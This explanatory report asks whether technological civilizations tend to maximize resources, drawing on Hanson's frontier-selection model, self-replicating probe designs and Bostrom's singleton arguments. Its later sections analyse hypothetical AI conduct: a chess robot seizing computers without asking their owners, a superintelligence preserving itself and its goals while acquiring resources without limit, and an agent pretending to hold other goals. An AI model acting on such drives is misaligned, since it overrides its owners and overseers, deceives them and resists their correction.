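# Do technological civilizations tend to maximize their resources? The arguments from competition and from a single dominant agent

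## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some writers on the long-term future and on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence hold that a technological civilization that survives long enough will tend to gather as much matter and energy as it can reach. It would start at home and expand to other stars, perhaps to other galaxies. Nobody has observed a civilization doing this, or any civilization besides our own, so the case for the claim is theoretical, based on ideas about competition and rational choice and on estimates of what machines the laws of physics allow.

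S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, gives the most compact version of the claim in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018). He calls technological life "ambitious" if it "seeks to maximize access to resources", and describes such life as "one generic endpoint of technological development". He gives two arguments for this, both about agents, meaning anything that pursues goals, whether a person, a state or a machine. If many agents compete, selection pressure favours the ambitious ones. If one agent dominates, it can achieve its goals more fully with more resources. This report calls the first argument the *competition route* and the second the *single-agent route*. The outcome in both is an *ambitious civilization*.

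The idea is older than Olson's word for it. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by whether they command the energy of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). The physicist Frank Tipler later used expansion to argue that we are alone. *A biologist looks at the numbers* (Ornstein, 1982) summarizes the argument of Tipler's *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981) as being that other civilizations would have filled our galaxy with self-copying machines that we could not have missed. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, the astronomer Carl Sagan thought that an advanced civilization would stop such machines from spreading. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* (Ellery, 2019) describes an often heated quarrel in which Sagan relied on the Copernican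 principle, that Earth's situation is nothing special, and Tipler on Occam's razor. From 2015 onward, Olson extended the question from one galaxy to the whole universe and calculated what astronomers could expect to see.

### One sentence, two citations

Olson states the two routes in a single sentence of his introduction and uses it as a premise. Most of the paper is about how many expanding civilizations would be visible from Earth, given how often they arise and how fast they spread. He cites a 1998 preprint by the economist Robin Hanson for the competition route and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the single-agent route. Readers who want to check the premise have to look for the argument in those two works.

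Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists racing from star to star and based his argument on selection. Selection occurs in a population whose members vary, pass their traits on, and differ in how many successors they leave. The traits of those that leave more successors then spread, whether or not anybody wants them to. Suppose that one colony in a hundred founds three daughter colonies, that the other ninety-nine found two each, and that daughters behave like their parents. By the twelfth generation, the faster-growing lineage accounts for more than half of the newest colonies, even though no colony has changed its behaviour. However, Hanson (2008) explained in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants may have all sorts of "personalities", some greedy and some restrained, and that which of them prevail depends on how strongly those descendants coordinate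 their behaviour.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on competition. It relies on the difference between a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps to achieve something else. For example, a student may want a diploma only to get a job. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share certain instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources, because energy and material are useful both for building cathedrals and for proving theorems.

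Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the limiting case of a dominant agent a *singleton*. He defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful AI, or a moral code that its adherents enforce on everyone. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that does little beyond guaranteeing security in the background while its inhabitants pursue their own ends. Such a singleton has modest goals, so the argument from a single dominant agent must include a reason why even modest goals call for ever more resources.

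The two arguments together seem to cover every case, since either one agent is in charge or several are. They support the claim only if each argument works for the cases it covers.

### Three readings of "generic"

"Generic" can mean that *most* surviving civilizations become ambitious. It can also mean, more weakly, that *some* do, so that ambition is a recurring outcome. Or it can mean that ambitious civilizations end up controlling most resources, even if there are few of them.

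In a hypothetical galaxy with 100 surviving civilizations, 97 keep to one star system each and want no more. The other three are ambitious, and each settles a million systems. The first reading is false because most civilizations did not become ambitious, while the second is plainly true. The third is also true, because the three ambitious civilizations hold 3,000,000 of the 3,000,097 settled systems, or over 99.99 per cent. If travel between stars were impossible, those three would be just as ambitious but would hold only three of the 100 settled systems, so the third reading, which is about resources, would be false too.

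Olson's papers seem to differ on how widely civilizations pursue resources. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) allowed that most advanced civilizations may stay at home. He needed aggressive expansion to be rare, since otherwise his model would contradict what we observe. He insisted only that the few who do expand will control essentially all the resources of the universe. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) found it "difficult to imagine a more general final state of technological activity" than the pursuit of as many resources as possible, which sounds like a claim about most civilizations. Yet the paper's calculation includes a free parameter for the fraction of human-stage civilizations that go on to expand. The result does not depend on the value of that parameter, so it does not require most of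 them to expand.

The readings also need to be tested against different evidence. Finding a thousand civilizations content to stay at home would be strong evidence against the claim that most civilizations become ambitious, but very weak evidence against a claim about how much of the universe ambitious civilizations control.

### Wanting, acquiring, expanding, being seen

Olson's definition concerns what a civilization seeks, but a telescope could detect only some of what it does, and its actions may not reflect its aims.

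A civilization may want resources and fail to acquire them, because physical limits keep them out of reach or stronger neighbours block it. It may also acquire a lot without expanding. The Sun puts out some twenty trillion times the power that humanity now uses, and a civilization could capture much of that with a swarm of collectors around its own star (a *Dyson swarm*, after the physicist Freeman Dyson) and never visit another. A civilization can also expand with little desire for resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a feasibility study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes groups that leave simply to escape a dominant power. It also describes a dominant power that sends "police probes" across the universe to prevent such escapes, without using the resources there. A civilization that fills its home galaxy and then stops has acquired resources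 and expanded, but it is not maximizing.

The claim that this resource use would be visible is a further assumption. Olson assumed for his calculations that expanding civilizations can be seen, but conceded in a footnote that some might hide, or might spread without using resources in any way that is visible at present.

The argument from a single dominant agent starts from what that agent wants. The argument from competition is about who reaches the next star first. That concerns expansion, and further steps are needed to show that a civilization would want, hold and visibly use everything within reach.

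### The machines both routes need

Both routes lead to civilizations of cosmic size only if three engineering premises hold. The first is that a civilization can build *self-replicating probes*, spacecraft that copy themselves using material they find. (They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines.) The second is that the probes can travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. The third is that starting the expansion takes about as many resources as building one probe, because replication supplies the later ones.

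The third premise follows largely from the first because the number of probes can double repeatedly. After 38 doublings, one probe becomes more than 250 billion, which is roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way. According to Olson, the home civilization has to build only one probe with general powers of replication and sufficiently detailed instructions.

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas 1980) gave the first serious engineering sketch of such a probe, enlarging an existing British design for an uncrewed starship. The vessel weighs about 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and cruises at about 12 per cent of light speed. On arrival it lands a 443-tonne "seed" on the moon of a giant planet. The seed spends 500 years building a factory, which then produces a new starship every 500 years. Freitas estimated that without the factory, the seed's own machines would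 need 390,000 years to build a starship. He noted that if humanity tested the system near home first, a single seed could be all it had to build at the start. He offered the design to show that such a probe was plausible, and said it was not a blueprint.

Thirty-three years later Armstrong and Sandberg went much further. They reasoned from two assumptions, that people can eventually do under their own control whatever nature already does, and that any task someone can perform, someone can automate. Since an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak, they thought 30 grams reasonable for a replicator, and took 500 tonnes, from Freitas's design, as the upper limit. In their scheme machines dismantle the planet Mercury in about 31 years and turn it into a Dyson swarm, which powers launchers aimed directly at every galaxy within reach. The probes carry rockets only for braking, and the choice of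 rocket fixes how fast they can go:

| Braking rocket | Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass per probe | Galaxies within reach | Swarm time needed, 30 g replicator | Swarm time needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

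The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator. Even the worst entry, 11,400 years, is nothing on an astronomical timescale, and the conclusion therefore survives a very large error in the size of the replicator. It is more sensitive to dust. At these speeds a speck can destroy a probe, so the sender has to launch spares. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(*d* × *A* × *ρ*),

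where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous particles. For the fastest probes and the farthest galaxies R comes to about 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg rounded up to 40. But the density sits in an exponent. Ten times as much dangerous dust would push R from 31 to several hundred trillion. They named dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of the design, and accepted that with ten times the dust it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

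Their study supports the claims about replication and speed better than the claim that a probe is "nearly free". The scheme begins with a dismantled planet and sends out at least hundreds of millions of probes. A civilization could instead send one probe and wait, but bringing a single 15-tonne fusion probe to 80 per cent of light speed takes 9 × 10²⁰ joules, more energy than humanity now uses in a year. A probe is therefore nearly free only for a civilization that is already very rich, such as one with a Dyson swarm. For a civilization without one, it would be a serious public expense.

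The dispute about replication continues. A 2022 article in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* is titled *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Ashworth (2022) considers the opposing claim, made in several recent papers, that such probes must fail after a certain number of generations and so can explore only a small part of the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves listed a low limit on technology among the possible reasons we see no other civilizations, but noted that it would have to apply to every species everywhere.

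How much a false premise weakens the arguments depends on which premise it is. If ships cannot travel at high speed, the expansion of the universe puts other galaxies out of reach, but not the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that slow ships could settle its disk in 50 million to a billion years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old. If compact robotic replicators cannot be built, crewed ships could still replicate, since they can carry couples and a factory. Such ships would weigh thousands of tonnes and accelerate poorly, and every launch would be a major undertaking, so a civilization with only a mild preference for more resources might decide not to expand. This especially weakens the single-agent argument, which relies on expansion being worthwhile for almost any goal. Olson acknowledged that his model would need heavy changes if neither machines nor people could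 travel between stars and multiply. In that case, a single agent could still want everything but would be limited to one star system, while the competition argument would lose the long series of colonies founding colonies on which selection acts.

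## The case from competition: selection at a moving frontier

Some astronomers had used selection to argue that colonists would become restrained before Hanson used it to argue that they would become greedy. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that violent societies do not last long once they have weapons of mass destruction, which leaves the peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. In 1984 Michael Papagiannis reasoned that every civilization must reach the limits of its own star system, and that only those that gave up material growth would survive. Hanson quoted both arguments at the start of *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He regarded them as intuitive sociology, which he wanted to replace with economic theory.

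The astronomers asked which civilizations survive at home. Hanson starts with a civilization that has survived and begun to send out colonies, and asks which of the colonists' descendants will make up the outer edge of the settled region a very long time later. His answer is the lineages that advance fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted. This process is *frontier selection*, and Hanson credits the idea to a comment by Carl Feynman. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a post to a mailing list, Hanson (1999) reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, but a later bibliography lists his text as unpublished.

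### The assumptions

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. Colonists send out "seeds", which might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. A seed that lands at a free oasis grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds.

Colonization becomes a contest if four assumptions hold. The colonists' values must differ, or be able to change from one generation to the next. Their colonies must be free to act on those values. Claims to empty stars must be unenforceable, so that each star goes to whoever arrives first. Finally, the wave of colonies must spread for a long time without meeting another civilization's wave, so that the fast lineages can get well ahead of the slow ones.

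The argument depends heavily on the assumption that no one can enforce property rights in unsettled space. On Earth, a government can sell land before anyone settles it because it can send police to remove squatters. Hanson doubts that anyone could stop colonizing seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, because the police would arrive after the seeds had built a colony.

He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which he finds plausible once people know the laws of physics well and have explored most of the useful designs. If technology kept improving, a ship that left later could overtake an earlier one, so a head start would matter less.

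*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's 2008 essay about life a million years from now, adds three physical conditions. Colonies gain little from developing neighbouring stars as a joint economy. No seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one flight, so the fastest way to travel very far is to stop often and rebuild. A colony can also defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it.

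The condition about joint economies does not fit recent human history well. Hanson admits that economies of scale have let people living far behind a frontier compete effectively with the settlers on it, and says he assumes such economies away for the stars. The condition about short flights matters because selection needs many generations. Sandberg notes in *Space races* that long-distance settlement involves few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies.

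### The growth factor

The model follows one generation, from the landing of a seed to the landing of the seeds that its colony sends out. It uses these symbols, in which *R* and *A* do not have the meanings they had in the dust formula above:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | Distance a seed flies from one colony to the next |
| *T* | Time from one landing to the next, covering both the stay at the star and the flight |
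| *v* | Speed of a seed in flight |
| *h* | Hardness of a seed, meaning how well it withstands the flight |
| *R* | Resources the colony has gathered by launch, after paying for the launch facility |
| *C*(*v*,*h*) | Cost of launching one more seed, which rises with speed and hardness |
| *b*(*v*,*h*) | How strongly distance wears down seeds of that speed and hardness |
| *A* | Number of seeds that colonists must launch for one, on average, to survive |

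The number of surviving seeds that each colony can expect to deliver to the next region is the growth factor

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) · A(b(v,h)x)).

The flight lasts *x*/*v*, so the stay lasts *T* − *x*/*v*, and *R* grows with the length of the stay. Dividing *R* by *C* gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that number by *A* gives the number that arrive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that colonists launch their seeds 75 years after landing and that the seeds fly 100 light years at 80 per cent of the speed of light. The flight takes 125 years, so *T* is 200 years and the lineage advances at half the speed of light on average. The colony has 4,000 units of resources at launch and each seed uses 100, so it launches 40 seeds, of which one in 20 survives. *G* is 4,000 / (100 × 20) = 2, so each colony founds two more.

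Every choice in the formula involves a tradeoff. A longer stay allows more seeds to be built but delays the next landing. Faster seeds shorten the flight but take more resources to build. Sturdier seeds also take more resources, but more of them survive. Longer flights mean fewer stops but more lost seeds.

### Why slack disappears

A lineage in which every colony founds two more cannot stay at the front if a rival advances faster. Suppose that the colony in the example doubled its resources during its last ten years before launch. A rival lineage that launches ten years sooner can send only 20 seeds, of which one survives. But its generations take 190 years, so it advances at 52.6 per cent of the speed of light and reaches each new region first, even though its numbers hold steady while the first lineage's double every generation.

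Hanson gives the argument in general form. If *G* is above 1 at what seems to be the leading edge, then some colonists can launch a little sooner, or fly a little farther, and still leave more descendants than they need to replace themselves. Those descendants pull ahead, multiply, and become the new leading edge. This can go on until no faster strategy would allow a lineage to replace itself. A stable edge therefore consists of colonists whose choice of *x*, *T*, *v* and *h* solves this problem:

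maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Here *x*/*T* is the average speed over a whole generation, including the stay. The condition on *G* rules out reckless expansion, because a lineage whose colonies each found only 0.9 new colonies on average will shrink to about half a per cent of its original size in 50 generations, however fast it travels.

At the solution, *G* equals 1. A leading colony may launch ten seeds or ten trillion, but on average one survives to found another colony. Hanson compares this with plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds, of which on average one grows to scatter its own.

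Individual colonists might not accept such odds, but losing one seed does little harm to a lineage with many seeds spread over a wide region. Hanson argues that any plausible caution about the lineage's fate therefore implies near indifference to the risk to any one seed. He makes an exception for dangers that strike a large region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst, because they can destroy many seeds together.

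The colonists in this race have first choice of the stars but still live frugally, because any resources they use for comfort delay the next launch or slow the next ship. Hanson compares their lives to the subsistence lives of wild animals and of most humans throughout history. He adds that the colonists could still find value and happiness.

In the model, if the danger per light year stays the same throughout a flight, colonists at the edge launch only once their colony's growth has begun to slow. While growth is still speeding up, each extra year at home multiplies the number of seeds by more than the year before did, so they do better to wait. Hanson inferred that colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here, after its long acceleration, had begun to slow.

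### What hardness and speed are worth

Flights kill so many seeds in this model that colonists will pay enormous sums for tougher ones. Suppose that the danger per light year is constant and that only one seed in a trillion survives the flight. Survival then falls exponentially with distance, just as it does in the dust formula for intergalactic probes. Doubling the hardness of the seed halves the exponent, which turns the survival rate into its square root:

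- a plain seed survives one time in 1,000,000,000,000;
- a seed twice as hard survives one time in 1,000,000;
- a seed four times as hard survives one time in 1,000.

A colony would therefore do equally well with a trillion plain seeds, a million seeds of double hardness or a thousand of quadruple hardness. The first doubling would be worthwhile even if each seed then took nearly a million times as many resources to make. The second would justify up to a thousandfold increase in resources per seed, and a third would justify an increase by a factor of only about 32. Hardening is worth less when the flight is less deadly. If half of the plain seeds already survived, doubling their hardness would justify only about 41 per cent more resources per seed.

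Small differences in speed also matter because they add up over generations. The Milky Way's disk is roughly 100,000 light years across. A lineage that averages 0.500 times the speed of light crosses it in 200,000 years, and one that averages 0.505 takes about 198,020. When the faster lineage arrives, about 1,980 years earlier, the slower one still has 990 light years to go. The faster lineage has already settled every good star along that stretch, and it keeps them because it got there first.

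On a single hop of 100 light years, the faster lineage gains only two years. If chance typically adds or removes 20 years per hop, nobody could tell from a few generations which lineage was faster. Over a thousand hops, however, good and bad luck largely cancel. The typical deviation for one line of descent is then about 630 years, while the faster lineage's advantage is 1,980 years. The argument therefore needs enough time for the difference in speed to outweigh chance.

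The selection argument does not require colonists to want to win. Hanson considers colonists who inherit only habits, such as launching a certain number of years after landing or building seeds of a certain speed. Selection would then act on those habits. He also considers colonists who want above all to be at the leading edge and calculate how to get there. He thinks one or two such founders could be enough to make behaviour near the edge close to optimal, given enough generations of competition.

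### What the colonists leave behind

Most of a large settled region lies well behind its edge. If colonists have spread 10,000 light years in every direction, the outermost 100 light years contain about 3 per cent of the volume. Who ends up with the resources therefore depends mainly on what happens in the other 97 per cent.

In the 1998 model, colonists fall behind through bad luck, such as a late launch or a slow flight, and Hanson assumes that they keep the preferences of their ancestors at the edge. They value a landing for the descendants that it may lead to. Formally, the value of landing at a free star is

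U = G × Q × U′,

where *Q* is the chance that a surviving seed finds its target free and *U′* is the value of landing there. Behind the edge, many good stars already have owners, so *Q* drops. Later generations respond by staying longer at each star, sending out more seeds, considering poorer stars and spending more to find out which ones are free. All of this takes time, and on average they fall still further behind. Hanson expects them to turn into gamblers who would give up a moderate speed for a chance at a very high one.

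There is a limit to how slowly they are willing to grow. The speed of the wave, *w*, satisfies

1/w = 1/v + m/g,

where *m* is the share of seeds lost per light year near the end of a flight and *g* is the yearly growth rate of the colony's resources at launch. The left side is the number of years that the wave takes to advance one light year. On the right, 1/*v* is the flying time, and *m*/*g* is the time that the colonists must spend at home to make up for the seeds that the flight destroys.

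Suppose that the wave moves at half the speed of light and that at least 1 per cent of seeds die per light year. The wave takes two years to cover each light year, and the seeds spend at least one of those years in flight. The colonists therefore have at most one year at home to make up the loss, so they cannot use any resource that grows by less than 1 per cent a year, or takes longer than about 70 years to double. A faster wave leaves more resources unused because it raises this minimum. At 90 per cent of light speed, the minimum is 9 per cent a year, a doubling time of less than eight years.

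Collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass might be far too slow for colonists in such a hurry. Hanson concluded that a wave of colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving large structures for us to see. He cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. John Barrow and Frank Tipler had predicted that colonists would exhaust all the material in their path. Hanson instead compared his colonists to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. When he announced the paper, he described large, almost lifeless regions littered with used-up oases and crashed seeds.

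Some systems would also escape colonization altogether, which helps to explain how Earth could lie untouched inside a region that colonists had crossed. But the proof shows only that colonization stops before the very last star, because even the richest colony can launch a limited number of seeds, and a seed is worth launching only if it has some chance of finding a free target. If the richest star had the resources for at most 1,000 seeds of the least demanding kind and colonists chose their targets blindly, this bound would still let them take 99.9 per cent of the stars. Hanson expected only a small residue of untouched oases. Most of the unused wealth in the model lies around stars that colonists visited, used briefly and then left.

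In his 1999 post, Hanson stressed that the material behind the frontier is mostly not "used up"; it just doesn't help colonists get ahead. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, the colonists might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets.

Astronomers could check the model's predictions. A wall of fresh activity should be visible at some distance, possibly very far away. Near us, the resources that allow the fastest growth should be scarcer than physics leads us to expect, with debris where they used to be. Hanson also suggested looking for wrecked seeds and their exhaust, since the colonists would have no obvious reason to hide their traces.

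The emptiness behind the frontier may not last, however. Colonists with other preferences could follow in a slower wave and live on what the first wave ignored. Hanson named this as perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He calculated that a second wave from the same origin, moving at much less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have covered much less than half of the volume that the first had covered. (Volume grows with the cube of distance, and 0.79 cubed is about one half.)

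That defence works only while the first wave is expanding into open space. Inside one galaxy, the slower wave soon catches up. If the first wave crosses the Milky Way at half the speed of light, a second at 79 per cent of that speed finishes about 53,000 years later. If the first wave passed through long ago, others would have had plenty of time to follow. When a correspondent pointed out that a second wave could specialize in the leftovers, Hanson agreed and suggested that a third and fourth might come too. He granted that life would eventually fill everything, but thought this might take longer than a simple analysis implies.

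By 2008 Hanson had a second reason to expect inhabitants behind the frontier, which was that some colonists might give up the race and stay put. Selection at the frontier only weakly disfavours leaving people behind, because a lineage loses little speed by leaving a tiny fraction of its resources at stars far from the front. Hanson thought that if a few colonists stayed at each star, or even at one star in many, they could soon develop the whole region and turn it from "dead and empty to lively and full". Since defence takes few resources, whoever settled first could hold on indefinitely.

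### Getting there first and keeping it

The model strongly supports one part of "maximize access to resources", which is reaching new resources as fast as possible. If its assumptions hold, colonists at the edge will reach new stars about as quickly as physics allows and will use the most valuable material there to reach the next ones.

The model gives much less support to the idea that civilizations would gather and hold as much as they can. The fastest colonists abandon nearly everything they pass, including resources that take too long to develop, even though these may include most of a star's energy. An agent that wanted as much energy as possible over the next ten billion years would stay at many of these stars to build collectors. Under the model's assumptions, colonists who did not stop would displace its descendants at the frontier.

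This matters for Olson's use of the paper because Hanson's colonists pursue resources only as far as doing so helps them advance. They may end up with access to an immense region, meaning they were free to take it, while controlling very little of it at any one time.

In the 2008 version, some colonists stay behind, and they or their descendants control most of the region. Because they are no longer competing at the frontier, selection there gives little evidence of what they want. Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary" because they depend on accidents in how colonists pass on their behaviour. Some might develop every asteroid, while others keep a garden and leave the rest alone. He expects local competition to favour some kinds of settlers eventually, but does not work out which. Concluding that resource maximizers would hold most of the resources would require a further argument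 about selection among settled neighbours.

Hanson's 1998 model allowed the interior of a colonized region to look almost untouched. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), he and his co-authors instead modelled "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily and visibly change the regions they occupy. They assumed that once a grabby civilization controls a region, some grabby civilization always will, and the region never looks natural again. They argued that expansions which harness resources usually change how a place looks, but conceded that this tendency is hardly an iron law.

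### How far the colonists coordinate

The argument from competition assumes that colonists cannot restrain one another. Hanson points out that in nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but larger groups mostly compete. Humans coordinate on a much larger scale through markets and governments, although even we have no strong world government. Whether evolutionary reasoning applies to our descendants depends on whether they coordinate on a much larger scale than we do.

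He describes an extreme case in which they do. A strong and stable central government ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality. Each colonist also works to prevent deviation among neighbours, descendants and their own future selves. If these colonists all preferred slow expansion, expansion would be slow, because there would be no variety for selection to act on.

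The timing of such control matters. Hanson calls the decisive period the "crucial era" and says it begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced forces later to overrun colonists who left without permission. It loses this advantage as growth and innovation slow. Once enough colonists with different personalities are moving away fast enough, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them effectively.

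Suppose a frontier 1,000 light years from home is moving at half the speed of light. A radio message from home takes 2,000 years to catch up with it. A warship travelling at 60 per cent of light speed takes 10,000 years, by which time the frontier is 6,000 light years from home. If the colonists' hops average 100 light years, the warship meets descendants who are 50 hops removed from the people it was sent to punish. The colonists at the front can reasonably ignore the threat of such punishment.

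This fits uncomfortably well with the earlier result that colonists who want their descendants to stay in the race should wait to leave until growth at home begins to slow. The home system also starts to lose its power to stop them at that point, so a government that wanted to prevent the race would have to act before the most serious competitors had any reason to go. Whether any government or agreement could keep control for so long is a separate question.

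Hanson says that, besides weak coordination, the evolutionary approach needs enough stability of personality from parents to descendants, enough generations and enough initial variety.

In the 2008 essay, Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his whole package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He thought even this would be very good forecasting over such a long time. In a later paper on grabby civilizations, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and his co-authors allow that there may be "only a tiny chance" that any one civilization ends up with internal selection that sustains rapid expansion. They consider the possibility worth studying because the few civilizations that did could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

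## The case from a single dominant agent: resources serve almost any goal

If one authority decides what every colony does, Hanson's race never starts. In the single-agent argument, such an authority would expand anyway, because more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal.

The argument comes from work on artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript from the same year, he names four basic resources: space, time, matter, and free energy (energy available to do work). He argues that having more of them helps with almost any goal. The chess robot needs computers to calculate its moves, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal does not require it to ask their owners first.

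Omohundro (2013) extended this reasoning to space in *Rational agents have universal drives*. An agent that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and keep others away from it, so it has a reason to search quickly. Because most resources lie beyond Earth, even the chess robot has a reason to explore the universe and to reach each region first.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but found the word misleading, since people file tax returns to avoid trouble and we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's machines have owners and competitors, and they hurry partly because someone else might take the resources first. Bostrom instead considers a superintelligent singleton, a single dominant agent far better at reasoning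 than any human, and argues that a very wide range of goals would still lead it to acquire resources without limit.

He argues that high intelligence does not make an agent's goals modest, and that mature technology can turn matter and energy to almost any use. With self-replicating probes, reaching each further star takes almost no extra effort, so he concludes that even a very small benefit justifies expansion.

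### Intelligence does not bring restraint

Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could apply that skill to curing diseases, or to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. A civilization could therefore be intelligent enough to cross the galaxy and still want to own it. Bostrom thinks we cannot assume that a superintelligence would have the traits people associate with wisdom, including the "renunciation of material acquisitiveness".

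Some philosophers would reply that certain goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational. The man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful agent will do. Bostrom argues similarly that even if some moral truths would motivate any fully rational agent, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them.

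The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that not all of them need be easy to build. It implies that intelligence brings neither restraint nor greed, so a brilliant agent could have the final goal of leaving the galaxy as it found it. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect restraint, but the case for acquisition has to come from the other premises.

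In Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence, an instrumental goal is convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and proposes five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, perfecting technology and acquiring resources.

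An agent's goal of preserving its final goals matters here because intergalactic expansion takes billions of years, and an agent that expected to want something else by then would have less reason to begin. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or drops part of them to save the resources needed to store it. A commentary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, calls the first exception odd, since the agent could keep its real goals and pretend to have others. It adds that if final goals can change so easily, arguments that rely on their stability are weaker. A singleton has few partners to reassure, so the first exception matters less for it than for an agent among equals.

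### What a singleton would do with a galaxy

People seek far more wealth than they need to live, and Bostrom attributes much of this to social motives, because it brings status, mates, friends and influence. A singleton has nobody to impress, so it might seem content with the computers that run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a related objection. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes him as saying that people who fear ambitious machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker thinks the desire to dominate comes from one primate species' evolutionary history, and that an intelligent system need not have it.

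Bostrom can accept all of this, because his argument doesn't assume that the singleton loves wealth or power. He claims only that resources have uses other than display, and that these uses multiply as technology improves. A cubic kilometre of asteroid rock is worth little to us because we can do little with it, but an agent with mature technology could turn it into computers that run its mind faster or for longer. It could also create more living beings, physical or simulated, or build backup systems and defences. Bostrom points out that such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

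For some goals, the case for expansion is very strong. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that a civilization could use the reachable universe to run at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives, each lasting a subjective century, assuming there are no other civilizations. A singleton that wanted as many happy lives as possible would lose nearly all of them if it stayed in its own galaxy. If the 4.13 billion galaxies within reach of the fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg considered are roughly alike, one galaxy could support only about one four-billionth of the total.

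An agent with a goal of this kind achieves more of it in proportion to the resources it has. Most human goals have diminishing returns instead. A second house is worth less to its owner than the first, and a hundredth may be a burden. For agents with goals like these, the argument depends on what they must give up to get the extra resources.

### The price of the next star

Bostrom expects this cost to fall radically as technology matures. Once an agent can build self-replicating probes, it needs to build and launch only one that works to settle a large part of the observable universe. In the talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong similarly argues that the size of the job is no longer an insurmountable barrier if machines can do all of it.

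An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reasoning is. Suppose that a singleton has 20 planets' worth of resources and that each planet's worth halves the gap between what it has achieved and complete success. Its 20 planets have narrowed the gap to about one part in a million. Building the first probe uses a thousandth of a planet's worth, which widens the gap by about 0.07 per cent of its size. The probes then bring in a galaxy's resources, which close the gap almost completely. The gain is about 1,400 times the loss, even though the singleton had already achieved 99.9999 per cent of what it wanted.

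Diminishing returns do not prevent expansion here, because an agent that would gain little from another galaxy also loses little by using a thousandth of a planet to expand.

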